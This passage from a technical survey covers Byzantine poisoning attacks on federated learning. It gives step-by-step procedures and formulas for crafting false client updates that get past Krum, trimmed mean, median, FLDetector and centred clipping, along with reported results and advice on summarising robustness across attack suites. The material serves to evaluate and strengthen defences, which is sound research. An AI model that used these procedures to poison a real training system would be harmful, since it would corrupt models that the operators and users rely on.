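Fang and colleagues were the first to build attacks around particular robust rules. Their clients send whole models rather than gradients. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be +1 if the parameter would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. Let w be the global model that the server would compute without the attack and w′ the one it computes with it. In every round the attacker tries to maximise

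sᵀ(w − w′),

which is large when the parameters move against the direction that training would have taken.

For Krum, the attacker wants the server to select one particular false model, which it restricts to the form w₀ − λs, where w₀ is the model the server has just sent out. The larger λ is, the more harm the false model does, but the less likely Krum is to select it. The search runs as follows:

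1. Compute an upper limit on λ from the distances between the honest models.
2. Assume that all f Byzantine clients send w₀ − λs, and check whether Krum selects it.
3. If not, halve λ and check again. Give up if λ falls below 0.00001.
4. Once Krum selects the false model, let one client send it and the others send random vectors within a distance of 0.01 of it. They support the first vector without being exact copies, which a server could easily spot.

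The search stops at the first λ that Krum accepts. If Krum would also accept every smaller λ, the best λ could be almost twice as large as the one found.

An attacker who cannot see the honest updates runs the same search using the models its own clients would have sent if they were honest. If no λ works, the attacker adds another copy of the false model to the simulation and tries again.

Attacking the trimmed mean or the median requires no search, as in the seven-client example. If a parameter would rise without the attack, all f of the attacker's clients send values below the smallest honest one. If it would fall, they send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues proved that this attack maximises their objective for the trimmed mean. An attacker without access to the honest updates estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own clients, then sends values three to four standard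 deviations below or above that mean.

The tests of these attacks used 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The table gives the error rates on MNIST of a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier.

| Error rate | No attack | Gaussian noise | Label flipping | Tailored, own clients' data only | Tailored, full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
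| Krum | 14% | 13% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 11% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

The two generic attacks make the three rules look equally safe. Under the tailored attacks, Krum is by far the worst.

An evaluator can find the largest displacement exactly for any rule that treats each coordinate separately and whose output never falls when an input rises, such as the median or the trimmed mean. The evaluator runs the rule twice per round, once with all false values very low and once with all of them very high, then picks the output further from the honest mean in each coordinate. The evaluator can then compare this displacement with the one found by any search meant to maximise displacement on these rules.

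Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned the approach into a general recipe. The false vector is

x̄ + γp,

where p is a fixed direction and γ a length to be found. They use three directions: straight against the honest mean, against the sign of the mean in each coordinate, and minus the standard deviation in each coordinate. What the attacker asks of γ depends on the rule:

- For Krum, γ is the largest value at which Krum still selects the false vector.
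- For MultiKrum, it is the largest value at which all f false vectors are among those averaged. The attack on Bulyan is similar.
- For the trimmed mean and the median, it is the value that gives the largest displacement.

The search starts with a large γ, lowers it when the false vector fails the test and raises it when the vector passes, halving the step each time. Unlike the search by Fang and colleagues, it keeps refining γ after its first success. However, the paper's pseudocode has a flaw. It lowers the starting value γ₀ by γ₀/4, then γ₀/8 and so on. These steps add up to γ₀/2, so the search can never go below half its starting value. If the largest γ that passes is smaller than that, the search finds nothing. Doubling the first step fixes this.

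The direction matters as much as the length. Against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, the standard-deviation direction reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, the sign direction by 16.3 and the straight reversal by 14.2. On MNIST with Krum, the straight reversal improved accuracy by 4.7 points, while the sign direction reduced it by 24.1. To choose a direction, an attacker that controls 20 clients can simulate a small training run with 20 honest and 4 Byzantine clients and use the direction that does the most harm there. In the settings that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried, the most harmful direction in the simulation was also the most harmful in the real training.

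They also designed two attacks for a server whose rule the attacker does not know. Min-Max looks for the largest γ at which the false vector is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖x̄ + γp − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. For the false vector, the sum over all honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

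Σᵢ ‖x̄ + γp − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

For any vector y, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest updates times ‖y − x̄‖², where x̄ is their mean. Min-Sum's condition therefore only requires the false vector to be no further from x̄ than the furthest honest update is, so the attacker can calculate γ directly. In the seven-client example, both attacks would send 8.

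*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the older attack by Fang and colleagues with the newer one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The defence was the trimmed mean, tested on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) with 20% of the clients Byzantine and very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). Accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under the older attack and 51% under the newer one. Shejwalkar is an author of both the newer attack and the comparison, but the result is plausible. Once all false values in a coordinate lie beyond the honest ones, the trimmed mean ignores their size. The 8-point gap must therefore come from coordinates where the two attacks push in opposite directions, or where the newer attack stays inside the honest range.

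### Attacks on a defence's own mechanism

A search designed for Krum or the median may miss the weaknesses of defences that do more than combine one round of updates. FLDetector, for instance, is designed to identify Byzantine clients from their behaviour over time. It predicts each client's next update from the client's previous one, plus a correction for how the global model has changed. A client whose updates are repeatedly far from the predictions gets a high suspicion score. The server splits the clients into two groups by score and removes the group with the higher average.

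Khan and colleagues built an attack in which each Byzantine client computes the update the server expects from it and adds a perturbation whose length equals the average prediction error over the clients. Its suspicion score is then close to average. The server bases each prediction on the client's last message, even if that message was false, so perturbations that keep pointing the same way should add up from round to round. The false updates can then drift far from the honest ones in steps that each look normal.

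On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even with small disturbances added to the data, FLDetector had made no mistakes before this attack. The attack changed that:

| Share of Byzantine clients that FLDetector missed | FedSGD | FedAvg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 80–100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30–60% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0–35% | 67–100% |

The ranges cover training runs with 5, 10, 15 and 20% Byzantine clients. On MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector also removed between 39 and 48% of the honest clients, so it did more harm than good. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it still caught every Byzantine client when they made up 5 or 10% of clients. Khan and colleagues also report a miss rate of 100% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, but FLDetector missed every attacker there even without the adaptive attack. The table does not show how much accuracy the model would lose, and a perturbation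 small enough to escape detection might also do little damage.

Centred clipping limits how far any client can pull the average by capping the length of each update's difference from a reference point, usually the previous round's aggregate, at a threshold τ. An attacker can know this reference point too. In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues used this in *Byzantines Can Also Learn from History*, positioning their false updates relative to the reference point.

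Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked several newer defences, including centred clipping, in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. They describe a simpler version of centred clipping that clips the length of the update itself, which is equivalent to using a reference point of zero. Their attack tailored to this version makes the false vector as long as possible without exceeding τ, so the server does not clip it. On Fashion-MNIST with τ = 10 and 20% Byzantine clients, the attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 40%. They also tested an attacker who had to guess τ. Guesses of 100 and 1,000, far above the true value, reduced accuracy to 11% and 10% respectively.

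The less informed attacker probably did better because the tailored attack avoided clipping, which is harmless to the attacker. Clipping shortens a long vector to length τ but keeps its direction. Each false vector in these tests was an honest gradient plus a long step in the opposite direction. A longer step reduces the honest gradient's share of the vector, and the vector still has length τ after clipping.

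For this version of the rule, the largest displacement follows from a short calculation. Suppose the honest updates are all shorter than τ. The Byzantine clients do best, by this measure, if they all send a very long vector opposite to x̄. After clipping, the server's average is

x̄ · ((n − f) − fτ/‖x̄‖) / n.

It points backwards when τ exceeds (n − f)/f times the length of x̄. This threshold is 4 times the length of x̄ with 20% Byzantine clients and 49 times with 2%. A small τ prevents this, but it can also slow training down. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy without any attack was 66% at τ = 10, 40% at τ = 1 and 12% at τ = 0.1. A higher learning rate might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

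Yang and colleagues ran backdoor attacks against the other defences. One of these defences, minimum-diameter averaging with momentum, averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. On Fashion-MNIST with 20% Byzantine clients, an existing backdoor attack succeeded on 1% of the chosen inputs, and one tailored to the defence succeeded on 99%. With 10% Byzantine clients, both succeeded on 1%. These results show that the defence does not always stop backdoors, but they do not show that it fails to protect ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that an accuracy attack in the style of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr failed completely against this defence and against FLDetector.

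The strongest attack on a defence is sometimes very crude. Fang and colleagues proposed a filter that computes the aggregate with and without each update and removes the updates that do the most harm on a small validation set. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked it with enormous false vectors. The robust rule inside the filter discards these vectors whether or not any single one is missing, so removing one hardly changes the aggregate. All updates therefore get similar harm scores, and some false vectors pass the filter. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8% to 10.5%, whereas ALIE had lowered it by only 6.5 points.

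This may not break the defence as its inventors described it. The collapse seems to require a server that simply averages the updates that pass the filter. Fang and colleagues instead had the server apply the robust rule again to the remaining updates, and a trimmed mean would still cut off enormous values.

### How much depends on the pairing of attack and rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested five attacks against the same six rules on CIFAR-10. One of the rules, adaptive federated averaging (AFA), discards updates whose direction differs too much from that of a weighted average. All the attackers here see the honest updates. The figures are means of three runs, converted from percentage points of accuracy lost to accuracy remaining.

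| Accuracy left | No attack | ALIE | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 23.4% | 9.9% |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 47.1% | 55.0% | 39.8% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.1% | 54.6% | 31.4% | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 44.9% | 51.9% | 26.1% | 34.2% | 21.9% |
| Median | 65.5% | 44.8% | 52.6% | 30.8% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
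| AFA | 66.8% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 35.3% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

AFA is the best defence under ALIE, by almost 14 points, and also under Min-Sum and the attack by Fang and colleagues. Under the tailored attacks it drops to fifth place, ahead of only Krum. The attack by Fang and colleagues looks weak against MultiKrum, Bulyan and AFA partly because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used its Krum version against all three.

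Fang and colleagues also tested attacks on rules other than those the attacks were designed for. In these tests the attacker knew only its own clients' data. The attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 14% to 70%, but the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15%. The attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate to 25% but left Krum's at 14%, so a test using only this attack would not reveal Krum's weakness.

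Adding a filter to a rule can change which attack is strongest. Without a filter, the trimmed mean had an error rate of 23% under the attack designed for it and 15% under the Krum attack. With a filter that removes updates according to their effect on the validation loss, the error rate was 12% under the trimmed-mean attack, the same as without an attack, but 18% under the Krum attack. An evaluator who tested the filter only with the attack that was strongest without it would have concluded that the filter solves the problem. Neither attack was adapted to the filter, so the worst-case error rate is probably higher than 18%.

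### Damage over a whole training

The searches above mostly maximise the attack's effect in a single round, but the shifts from all rounds add up in the model. If each shift has length a and the direction is always the same, the model moves in proportion to 100a after 100 rounds. If the direction is random each time, the shifts largely cancel, and the total is closer to 10a. Shifts half as long but always in the same direction would therefore move the model about five times as far as the random ones.

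If the honest values are spread evenly around their mean, chance decides which direction gives the larger displacement of the median or the trimmed mean in a given coordinate and round. The attack that is strongest in every single round would then push back and forth. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues got better results against these two defences by choosing a direction. They compared an objective that rewards any deviation from the model that would result without an attack with one that rewards only deviation against the direction of training. Both did well against Krum, but the second was substantially better against the trimmed mean and the median.

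The defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest out along it. On MNIST, some of ALIE's false updates got past this filter although they lay far from the honest mean, yet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suspect that ALIE's direction is ineffective on MNIST.

Yueqi Xie, Minghong Fang and Neil Gong argue that the false updates of earlier attacks partly cancel one another during training. To prevent this, their 2024 attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it to the end, so that only the size of the false updates changes from round to round. It needs no knowledge of the honest updates.

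An attack that pushes in the same direction every round is easier to detect if the server remembers what each client sent. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues, 2020) proposed a server that adds up each client's gradients over many rounds and excludes clients whose sums stray too far. Suppose a Byzantine client shifts a parameter by half a standard deviation in every round. The shift is indistinguishable from noise in a single round, but after 100 rounds the shifts add up to 50 standard deviations, while the noise in an honest client's sum has grown only to about 10. If the clients hold very different data, though, honest clients also deviate in the same direction round after round, which makes them harder to distinguish from Byzantine clients.

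A search that looks at only one round is unsuitable for defences that remember earlier rounds, because the attacker has to keep a running total within what the server tolerates and may gain from behaving honestly for a while before it attacks.

### Signs that a search has failed

When an attack does little damage, the defence may be strong or the search for the attack may have been poor. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained classifier, faced this problem earlier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend tests that any competent attack should pass. For example, an attacker with more freedom must do at least as much damage, and an attack designed for the defence must do at least as well as a generic one, because a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one.

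*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows why such checks are needed. Its attacks got past thirteen published defences that their designers had already tested with their own attacks.

Several results above fail these checks. In the centred clipping experiments, the attacker who guessed the threshold beat the one who knew it. In the same experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a guessed threshold of 100 was 10% with 2% Byzantine clients, 32% with 5% and 8% with 10%. An attacker with 5% of the clients could have done what the attacker with 2% did, so 32% is not the worst case.

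Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report similar cases. Against the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, their tailored attack lowered accuracy by 24.3 points and the generic Min-Max attack lowered it by 29.7. Against Bulyan on MNIST, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and ALIE by 9.2. Min-Max also lowered MultiKrum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 points more when the attacker could not see the honest updates than when it could. They attribute this last result to randomness between training runs, which is possible with three runs per figure. The 5.4-point gap on FEMNIST is larger, and the search for the tailored attack may have settled on the wrong direction or length in that case.

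Fang and colleagues found that Krum's error rate under their attack fell when the share of Byzantine clients rose from 5% to 10%. In their experiments the server is given the number of Byzantine clients, f, and Krum uses f to decide how many neighbours to count, so changing the number of attackers also changes the rule. To test the attack alone, an evaluator should fix the server's f at the larger value and vary how many clients actually attack.

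More computing time does not guarantee a stronger attack. Fang and colleagues spent ten days on a graphics processor producing 240 poisoned training examples with a method designed for training on a single machine. On a single machine, the examples raised the error rate from 10% to 16%. When the Byzantine clients trained on them in a federated system with the trimmed mean, the error rate rose only from 12% to 13%. An attack on the trimmed mean that takes far less computation raised it to 27% with knowledge of the Byzantine clients' data alone. Part of the gap comes from the threat model, because the poisoned examples change only the training data, while the other attack lets the Byzantine clients send any vectors.

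### Choosing attacks for one defence

An evaluator with a limited budget could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the defence exactly as the server will run it, including what happens after any filter. Give the attacker all of this except the random numbers the server draws during training.
2. Run ALIE and IPM with a searched factor, with both signs and a wide range of lengths. Add Min-Max, Min-Sum and one attack with enormous vectors.
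3. For a rule that works coordinate by coordinate, compute the largest one-round displacement exactly, and also try the version that always pushes against the direction of training.
4. For any other defence, list each test that an update has to pass. For each test, look for the most harmful vectors that pass it, and allow the Byzantine clients to send different vectors. If the defence keeps a history, plan the attack over as many rounds as it remembers.
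5. Carry out full trainings with the most promising candidates and choose by final accuracy. Displacement is useful for narrowing the field, but not for the final choice.
6. Repeat the attack with more Byzantine clients and with more knowledge. If the damage shrinks, or if a generic attack does better than the tailored one, go back to step 4.
7. Publish the result of every attack tried, along with the directions and ranges searched, so that others can see where a stronger attack might still be hiding.

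## Combining results over several attacks

When an evaluator has run several attacks on several defences, the results form a table with one row per defence and one column per attack. Ranking the defences requires one number per row. Let acc(F, a) be the accuracy with defence F under attack a, averaged over repeated runs. Researchers commonly use one of three summaries:

- the accuracy under one common attack, the same for every defence,
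- the mean of acc(F, a) over the k attacks in the suite,
- the minimum of acc(F, a) over the suite, which is the worst-case score.

### Eleven defences under five attacks

The table below gives results from Allouah and colleagues' MNIST experiment with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). Each entry is the highest test accuracy (%) in 800 rounds, averaged over five seeds. The column of means was calculated from the published figures.

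| Defence | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 | 34.24 | 10.19 |
| Bucketing + Krum | 44.78 | 36.10 | 56.21 | 47.54 | 94.92 | 55.91 | 36.10 |
| NNM + Krum | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 | 84.31 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 | 81.25 | 57.86 |
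| Bucketing + geometric median | 39.83 | 44.73 | 96.22 | 91.30 | 97.68 | 73.95 | 39.83 |
| NNM + geometric median | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 | 86.85 | 75.27 |
| Median | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 | 42.71 | 19.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 | 60.05 | 27.45 |
| Bucketing + median or trimmed mean | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 | 62.84 | 42.80 |
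| NNM + median | 80.52 | 75.20 | 93.42 | 85.10 | 97.38 | 86.32 | 75.20 |
| NNM + trimmed mean | 79.04 | 79.91 | 94.75 | 84.78 | 96.02 | 86.90 | 79.04 |

The median and the trimmed mean share a row after bucketing because they become the same rule. The 17 updates go into nine buckets, up to four of which contain a false update. The trimmed mean therefore drops four values from each end, leaving only the middle one, which is the median.

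For the plain rules, the most damaging attack is ALIE against Krum, IPM against the median, and sign flipping against the geometric median and the trimmed mean. No single attack is therefore the worst case for all four.

The best defence also depends on the attack. The plain geometric median scores highest under ALIE, the trimmed mean with NNM under IPM, and Krum with NNM under Mimic. The geometric median with bucketing scores highest under label flipping and sign flipping, and under Mimic it scores only 0.01 points below Krum with NNM. But its score falls to 40% under ALIE, below the plain geometric median's lowest score under any attack.

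A count of first places does not measure how badly a defence does where it loses, so it would favour a defence with a serious weakness. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) reports such a count for several aggregation rules, alongside an accuracy averaged over attacks, data splits and shares of affected clients.

Whether NNM appears to help the geometric median also depends on how the results are summarised. Under ALIE alone, the geometric median reaches 92.01% without NNM and 81.26% with it, so NNM appears to do harm. But the minimum over the five attacks rises by 17.4 points with NNM, from 57.86% to 75.27%. The mean also rises, but by only 5.6 points, from 81.25% to 86.85%.

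In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues consider it unhelpful to report that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, especially if one of the attacks is weak. An attacker who can run both will choose whichever works better against the defence in use.

The order of the defences can also depend on whether they are compared by mean or by minimum. With bucketing, the geometric median has a mean 11 points higher than the median's, but a minimum 3 points lower. With five seeds, the 3-point gap may well be chance, so the two are better described as equally bad in the worst case.

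### What a mean over attacks assumes

A plain mean is the expected accuracy if the attacker draws one of the k attacks at random, each with probability 1/k, and ignores which defence it faces. If attack a has probability pₐ instead, the expected accuracy is

Σ pₐ · acc(F, a), summed over the suite.

The minimum is the lowest value this sum can take over all choices of probabilities. It is the expected accuracy against an attacker who always picks the most damaging attack in the suite.

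The ranking of defences can depend on how likely each attack is. Suppose ALIE has probability p and the other four attacks are equally likely. The expected accuracy of the plain geometric median is then 92.01p + 78.57(1 − p), and with NNM it is 81.26p + 88.25(1 − p). The geometric median is therefore the better choice without NNM if p is above 0.47.

Even with equal weights, the mean depends on which attacks the evaluator chose to list. Sign flipping is a special case of IPM, so this family of attacks receives two fifths of the weight in the table above. Adding weak attacks to a suite also raises the mean. If Krum faced five more attacks under which it reached 95%, its mean would rise from 34% to 65%, but its minimum would stay at 10% because ALIE would still reduce it to guessing.

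Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, give a practical argument for the mean. They imagine a multinational company that trains a separate model in each region, where different regions face different attackers. The company wants one figure for the overall reliability of its models, for example for an internal report. They define the impact of an attack as

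I = |ψ₀ − ψ*|,

where ψ₀ is the test accuracy without attackers and ψ* the accuracy under the attack, and then average I over the attacks.

Yue and colleagues run experiments with 30 clients, uneven data and 100 rounds of training. They propose two hybrid defences that combine existing rules. In every round, Hybrid-R computes the output of each rule and uses the one that gives the lowest loss on 100 clean examples. Hybrid-NR, which needs no clean data, passes the rules' outputs to FreqFed, an existing defence that groups updates by their low-frequency components and averages the largest group. They report that the mean impact on both hybrids stays well below 10 points even when 30 to 50% of the clients are Byzantine.

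FreqFed by itself also has a good mean when at least 20% of the clients are Byzantine, but it fails under sign flipping. The mean does not show such a failure. Suppose a defence loses 72 points under one of six attacks, which makes the model useless, and nothing under the other five. Its mean impact is 12 points, the same as for a defence that loses 12 points under every attack. Yue and colleagues also publish the results for each attack separately, and they state that a general-purpose rule should perform well on average and avoid bad worst cases.

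Even in the example of the multinational company, equal weights are justified only if attackers do not adapt to the defence. If the company uses FreqFed everywhere and this becomes known, attackers in all regions can switch to sign flipping. The mean impact would then approach the impact of sign flipping alone.

If ψ₀ comes from training with the same defence, measuring impact instead of accuracy favours defences that already perform badly without attackers, because they have less accuracy to lose. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, ALIE lowered accuracy by 9.9 points with Krum and 20.7 with the median. Krum looks twice as robust by impact, but the median produced the slightly more accurate model under attack (44.8% against 43.6%). Measuring every defence against the same attack-free model avoids this problem. The absolute value in the definition can also mislead, because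 it counts an accidental gain in accuracy as damage.

### The best round and the last round

The ByzFL library of González and colleagues uses a version of the minimum that they call worst-case maximal accuracy. For a fixed number of Byzantine clients and a fixed level of heterogeneity, it works as follows:

1. Train the model under each attack that the user has listed.
2. For each attack, record the highest test accuracy the model reaches at any point in training.
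3. Report the lowest of these accuracies.

If acc(t, a) is the test accuracy after round t under attack a, the score is

minₐ maxₜ acc(t, a).

The last column in the table by Allouah and colleagues gives the same score, calculated after averaging each maximum over five seeds. ByzFL computes the score separately for every combination of f and heterogeneity and shows the results as a heatmap, so a good result with two attackers does not offset a failure with six. González and colleagues argue that defences often do well against the attacks they were designed for and worse against others, which makes a minimum over attacks the fairer comparison.

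Apart from sampling noise, the score is never lower than the finished model's accuracy under the true worst attack. It may be higher because the suite may not include that attack, and because accuracy in the best round is at least as high as in the last.

To keep the model from the best round, a server must be able to identify that round. This requires clean labelled data, which a server in federated learning often does not have. It can't rely on training accuracy reported by the clients instead, because Byzantine clients can lie about it. A server with 100 clean examples, as in Hybrid-R, could make a rough choice, since the standard error of its estimate would be 4 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. But if one defence uses such data, an evaluator should let every defence use it, and some may benefit more from using it for something other than choosing a round.

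How much the best round overstates a defence's performance depends on how training goes. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy for the first 100 of 800 rounds, then drops to 10% and stays there. Its accuracy is 90% in the best round, 10% in the last round, and 20% on average in a round chosen at random. The random choice matters because this experiment trains with momentum, and the convergence theorem that Allouah and colleagues prove for that method applies to a model drawn at random from all rounds, not to the one with the highest test accuracy.

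An attack that starts late, like the IPM attacks of Xie and colleagues, causes the largest discrepancy. The best-round score could not fall below the accuracy reached before the attack, even if the attack destroyed the model. An attacker who behaved honestly for the first few hundred rounds would therefore hardly lower the score.

Taking the best round separately for each attack also lets the stopping time depend on the attack, which the server does not know. For example, a defence might reach 90% after 100 rounds under attack A and then collapse to 10%, but under attack B reach 40% after 100 rounds and 85% after 800. Its score is 85%, the lower of the two best results. But a server that stops after 100 rounds gets 40% in the worst case, and one that stops after 800 gets 10%.

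There are still good reasons to use the best round. Accuracy fluctuates from round to round, particularly with uneven data, and the last round may fall in a dip. A low score is also more convincing when it comes from the best round. Krum's 10% under ALIE, averaged over five runs, means that the model learned nothing useful at any point in 800 rounds. For high scores, the evaluator should also report the average over the last 50 rounds or so, which smooths out the fluctuations, still shows a collapse, and requires no extra training.

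### Where the minimum misleads

A defence's minimum over a suite depends on how strong the suite's attacks are against it. With all five attacks in the table above, the trimmed mean has a minimum of 27%. Without sign flipping it would be 37%, and with only ALIE, IPM and Mimic it would be 70%. With only those three attacks, the trimmed mean would rank above the geometric median, whose minimum would be 66%.

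An evaluator should keep the fixed versions of an attack in the suite alongside the tuned one. Sign flipping is IPM with a fixed factor, and in this experiment it reduced the trimmed mean to 27%. The tuned IPM attack left it at 70%, even though it searched for the most damaging factor. The search range may not have included the factor for sign flipping. More likely, the factor that gave the largest displacement in each round was not the one that did the most damage over the whole of training.

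The strength of each attack matters as much as its presence. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proposes a rule, TQ, that moves an estimate towards the updates within a distance τ and ignores the others. One experiment on MNIST has 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and six attacks. Besides familiar ones, the suite contains bit flipping, which in this field usually means that a client reverses the sign of its update. These are the accuracies for four of the seven rules:

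| Accuracy | Gaussian noise | ALIE | Bit flipping | IPM | Label flipping | Mimic | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 94.86% | 93.36% | 93.63% | 88.08% | 95.04% | 93.57% | 88.08% |
| Krum | 95.84% | 93.25% | 12.62% | 93.09% | 95.86% | 88.25% | 12.62% |
| Huber | 96.67% | 95.86% | 9.82% | 32.28% | 97.19% | 96.48% | 9.82% |
| TQ | 96.15% | 95.03% | 95.76% | 96.32% | 96.31% | 95.45% | 95.03% |

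TQ has the highest minimum of all seven rules, 7 points above the median, which is second. Without the bit flipping and IPM attacks, however, Huber, a rule closely related to centred clipping, would beat TQ with a minimum of 95.86%.

TQ's designers chose the strength of the IPM attack themselves. Earlier work had used false vectors a tenth as long as the honest mean, which they considered too weak because even plain averaging can cope with it. With their setting and these client numbers, the false vectors are nine times as long as the honest mean. A rule that ignores distant vectors is well suited to resisting such an attack. Krum also survives it with 93%, although Xie and colleagues had broken Krum with short IPM vectors. A suite with both lengths would have been a harder test.

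TQ scores lowest under ALIE, which stays close to the honest updates. Its score under that attack falls from 95.0% with five Byzantine clients to 91.5% with seven. TQ is probably weakest against false vectors in the region just inside τ, where the rule still counts them in full. None of the six attacks searches for that region. The minimum of 95% is therefore good evidence that TQ withstands crude attacks, but much weaker evidence that it withstands an attacker who knows the rule.

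A suite can also consist entirely of attacks designed against older or different rules. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 comparison, AFA, which filters updates by direction, ranked fifth of six rules under tailored attacks. The minimum over the four attacks not tailored to each rule would have ranked it second. Taking the minimum did not reveal AFA's weakness because none of the four attacks exploited it.

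New defences are especially likely to benefit from this, because nobody has had time to attack them. Yue and colleagues therefore designed an attack, TrapSetter, against their own hybrids. It looks for a badly performing model close to the honest one and steers the server towards it. With at least 30% Byzantine clients, its impact on Hybrid-R was 5 to 15 points greater than that of the other attacks. They also note that IPM may do more damage than TrapSetter to rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. A suite that replaced IPM with TrapSetter could therefore make these older rules look better than they are.

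Running an additional attack on only some defences makes the comparison unfair, because an extra attack can lower a defence's minimum but never raise it. Suppose someone proposes the trimmed mean as a new defence and runs sign flipping and label flipping only on its rivals. The trimmed mean would then beat the geometric median by 70% to 58%, although it loses by 27% to 58% when both face the same five attacks.

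Tailored attacks make it harder to keep the lists equal, since each defence needs its own attack. The evaluator can solve this by running every tailored attack on every defence. With eleven defences, eleven tailored attacks and five seeds, this takes 605 trainings for each setting. Running each tailored attack only on its own defence would take 55, but then the minimum would also depend on how hard the evaluator searched for each attack.

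### Attackers who combine attacks

Even with a complete list of attacks, the minimum over the columns may miss the worst case, because each column covers only the case where all Byzantine clients run the same attack from start to finish. The threat model usually allows different clients to run different attacks, or clients to switch attacks between rounds.

Research on adversarial examples has a related problem. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library for attacking image classifiers, warns that the error rate under the worst single attack can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose each of 100 attacks fools the classifier on a different 1% of the images. The error rate under each attack is then 1%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds every time. The library therefore offers attack bundling,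 which tries all the attacks on each image and counts the image as an error if any attack succeeds.

This method does not apply directly to Byzantine attacks. Training under ALIE and training under IPM produce different models, and the server deploys only one, so the attacker cannot combine one model's mistakes on some images with the other's mistakes on the rest. The attacker can, however, freely choose which attack each client uses in each round.

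Yue and colleagues tested such combinations. FreqFed withstood IPM and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when each was used alone, but its performance dropped sharply when half of the Byzantine clients ran one attack and half ran the other. They attribute the failure to FreqFed's clustering step, because mixed groups of false updates can disrupt it. FreqFed's minimum accuracy over these two columns would therefore be higher than its accuracy under the combined attack.

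Combining attacks does not always help the attacker. Balance, a defence that compares each update with one computed from clean reference data, lost more than 40 points of accuracy to Neurotoxin alone when at least 20% of the clients were Byzantine. It lost less than 40 when half of the attackers switched to IPM. Splitting the attackers leaves fewer clients running each attack, and the two attacks may pull the model in different directions. The paper on TQ also tests a mixture, in which six Byzantine clients each run a different one of the six attacks. TQ does best in that test, but an equal mixture is a convenient choice, not the result of a search for the worst one.

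### Using both summaries

The minimum matches a robustness claim more closely. Adding easy attacks cannot improve it, and it does not require estimating how often each attack occurs. If a defence has a minimum of 10%, at least one permitted attack makes it useless.

The minimum cannot separate two defences that both fail completely under some attack, even if one of them fails under several more, but the mean can. In the experiment with TQ, Huber and Krum have minima of 9.8% and 12.6%, both close to guessing. Huber's mean is lower (71.4% against 79.8%) because it also fails under IPM. The minimum also depends on a single column, so one faulty run or programming error can change it greatly.

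A mean is the right summary when someone can estimate how likely each attack is. If the Byzantine clients are faulty machines rather than opponents, the faults do not adapt to the defence, and the operator may know from records how often each kind occurs. The weights in the mean should then come from those records instead of being equal.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports both for 16 defences of image classifiers, and concludes that robustness against the worst of several imperceptible attacks remains a significant open problem.

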